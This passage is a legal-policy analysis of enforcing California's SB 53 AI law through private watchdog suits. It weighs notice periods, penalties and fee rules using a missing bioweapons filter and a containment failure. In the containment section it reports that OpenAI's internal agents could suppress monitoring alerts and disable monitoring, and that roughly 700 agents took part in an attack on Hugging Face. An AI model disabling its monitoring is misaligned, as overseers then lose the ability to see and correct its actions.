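Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, then releases a model without it. SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarize the steps the developer took to follow its framework for that model. Ten days after the release, a watchdog sees that the report doesn't mention the filter and mails its notice. The day of mailing is day 0.

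If the developer does nothing and the attorney general doesn't sue, the watchdog can sue on day 60. It can ask the court to order the developer to add the filter or withdraw the model, and to impose a penalty of up to $1 million. If the watchdog wins, the developer pays the penalty to the state and probably pays the watchdog's legal fees as well as its own. If the watchdog loses a reasonable case, each side pays its own legal fees.

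The result depends heavily on when the developer adds the filter. The table assumes that the watchdog files on day 60 if the filter is still missing, and that the developer is unlikely to remove the filter later.

| Filter added | Private suit | Penalty | Watchdog's legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | No | None | None |
| Day 59 | No | None | None |
| Day 75 | Yes, the penalty claim survives | Up to $1 million | Developer probably pays if the court imposes a penalty |
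| Only after a court order | Yes | Up to $1 million | Developer probably pays |

By complying on day 59, the developer avoids the suit, the penalty and the fee award. The violation has ended, so the watchdog has no case, and no court can order a penalty or issue the "final order" that subdivision (d) requires for fees. The developer also avoids handing over internal documents. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and a watchdog that sued could ask for them.

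Adding the filter on day 5 saves the developer nothing compared with adding it on day 59. The longest violation that carries no private penalty lasts

days until someone sends a notice + 59 days.

In this example that is 69 days. If releasing the model without the filter earned the developer an extra $200,000 a day, it would gain $13.8 million. Even if the attorney general then won the maximum penalty for one violation, the developer would still be $12.8 million ahead, before legal costs.

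On one reading, the law has achieved compliance with little effort. The public gets the filter after just a letter, and no judge has to decide what the framework meant. Without the clause, the developer might never have added the filter, since the attorney general can't get an order for it under SB 53 alone. The developer can fix the problem without exposing itself to a private claim for money. The attorney general also has a copy of the notice and can still seek a penalty for the breach after it has ended.

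The other reading is that the developer loses nothing by waiting to be caught. More watchdogs would find violations sooner, but they couldn't make a violation unprofitable as long as the developer always complied on day 59. Developers would know this before releasing their models, so the clause would do little to discourage them from leaving out safeguards. A developer might even comply by rewriting its framework. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who said SB 53 basically requires a developer only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it." Johnston noted that developers can change the plan as needed.

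The first reading seems right for violations whose harm builds up slowly or can be undone, such as a missing transparency report. The second is more convincing for the biological-weapons filter, because someone could get dangerous help on the first day, and adding the filter on day 59 would not undo that. The attorney general's power to sue afterward weakens the second reading, but only if the office uses that power often enough for developers to expect a suit.

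### A containment failure already in court

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face is a real example of the third case. Suppose the clause had been in force and a watchdog wanted to argue that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework about containing models during tests. If the watchdog mailed its notice on November 17, 2026, the day after the state sued, it could sue on January 16, 2027, provided it overcame two obstacles.

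One possible obstacle to the watchdog's suit is the government's case. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes claims for public nuisance and unfair competition, but none under SB 53. The scrap-metal precedent suggests that a case on other grounds probably would not block the watchdog. However, the department had said in September that the state was working to hold frontier labs accountable under SB 53 as well as its consumer laws. The watchdog's notice would give the department sixty days to seek to add a claim under the adherence duty, which could block the watchdog before it was allowed to file.

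The watchdog would also have to show that another failure was likely, because the attack ended in July. The state's case would help the watchdog show this. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 loss-of-control incidents. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would answer that it has since isolated its testing environments more strictly, tightened limits on internet access and added monitoring. The judge would have to decide whether those changes had removed the risk by the day the watchdog sued.

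If the watchdog overcame both obstacles, it could seek an order making OpenAI keep its promise, plus a penalty paid to the state. The order might add little to what the attorney general is already requesting, but the penalty could add more, because the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a violation by each entity would bring the total to about $3.5 million. A single breach of the framework can cost $1 million under SB 53, although the state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits, which could be worth much more.

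OpenAI would pay any penalty to the state. If the watchdog won, OpenAI would probably pay the watchdog's legal fees too. But if OpenAI settled with the state first, the judge in the watchdog's case might have nothing left to order. Without a final order in its own case, the watchdog would have to pay its own lawyers.

A group that had lost money because of OpenAI's conduct might ignore the clause and sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs did. Subdivision (e) would preserve that option. If courts accepted a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" business practice, plaintiffs who met the Unfair Competition Law's injury requirement could avoid both the waiting period and the government bar. Legislators who wanted those limits to apply to every private suit over SB 53 would have to state that explicitly.

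### Changing one rule at a time

The next table shows what would happen if legislators changed one rule and kept the rest of the clause. The second case assumes the developer adds the filter on day 59. The narrower government bar would apply only if the attorney general's complaint identified the same breach of SB 53. The table uses the catalyst rule from *Graham*, which applies only if someone has sued.

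| Change | Late report | Missing filter | Containment failure | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No private suit | No private suit | Possible from January 16 if another failure is likely and the state isn't enforcing the same duty | None |
| Thirty days' notice | No private suit, because the wait ends on June 16 and the report arrives on June 15 | Suit from day 30, with a possible penalty and fees | Possible from December 17, on the same conditions | Suits against developers that are already building the fix |
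| Suits over repeated past violations | Only if earlier reports were late too | Clearly allowed only if the developer has left out promised safeguards before | No need to prove that another failure is likely if earlier ones broke the same duty | Public accounts of past failures become evidence for private suits |
| Catalyst rule | No change | No change | Fees possible without a final order | Disputes over why the developer changed |
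| Narrower government bar | No change | No change | A general SB 53 claim by the state would not block the suit | Two cases over the same conduct |

For late reports, allowing suits over repeated past violations matters most, but plaintiffs would still struggle to learn of a pattern. Even with a thirty-day notice period, a developer could file its report before the wait ended. A more useful change would be to publish the dates when each developer discovered and reported its incidents, perhaps a year later and without describing what happened. SB 53 currently requires the Office of Emergency Services to anonymize and aggregate its annual report, so legislators would have to amend that rule. Publishing the dates would also help the attorney general if someone outside the government noticed a pattern first.

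The shorter notice period matters most for the missing filter. With thirty days' notice, the longest violation that escapes a private penalty falls from 69 days to 39, and the developer's gain falls from $13.8 million to $7.8 million, which is still large. If the filter takes eight weeks to build, the watchdog could sue even a developer that started work the day it received the notice. A judge could take that effort into account when setting the penalty, though SB 53 mentions only severity, and the developer would still have to pay its lawyers.

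The catalyst rule doesn't help the watchdog if the developer adds the filter on day 59, because the watchdog has not sued, but it does matter if the developer is on course to finish on day 70. Under the copied fee rule, that developer might hope that the watchdog would drop the case once the filter was in place, rather than spend more money to win a penalty for the state. With a catalyst rule, the watchdog could stop litigating and ask for its fees, so some developers would work faster to finish by day 59. California might already have this rule in practice, because subdivision (e) preserves other remedies and courts could apply the state's general fee law alongside the clause.

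For the containment failure, the most important change depends on whether the attorney general's case includes an SB 53 claim. If it never does, the watchdog's main problem is proving that another failure is likely, so allowing suits over repeated past violations helps most. If the state adds such a claim, the watchdog also needs the narrower bar, because changing only one of the two rules could leave it unable to sue.

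Allowing suits over repeated past violations would be hardest on candid developers, because a company that publicly describes 27 failures gives plaintiffs 27 possible examples of a pattern. Legislators could reduce this problem by allowing such suits only when the earlier failures broke the same promise, or by lowering penalties for failures the developer disclosed promptly.

A less drastic option would be for an AI law to allow a suit when the developer's record gives reasonable grounds to expect another failure, even if the developer has just changed its safeguards. This would resemble the "reasonableness" standard that the First Circuit adopted before *Gwaltney*, when appeals courts disagreed about suits over past violations. *Citizen Suits and Civil Penalties Under the Clean Water Act*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, preferred that standard and criticized the two extremes of almost never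 allowing such suits and always allowing them.

Under the narrower government bar, OpenAI could have to defend two cases over one attack. The value of the second case depends partly on what the state requests. A second suit adds little if the state is already seeking an order that would make OpenAI keep the framework promise. But if the state asks only for money, the watchdog may be the only party asking a judge to enforce that promise.
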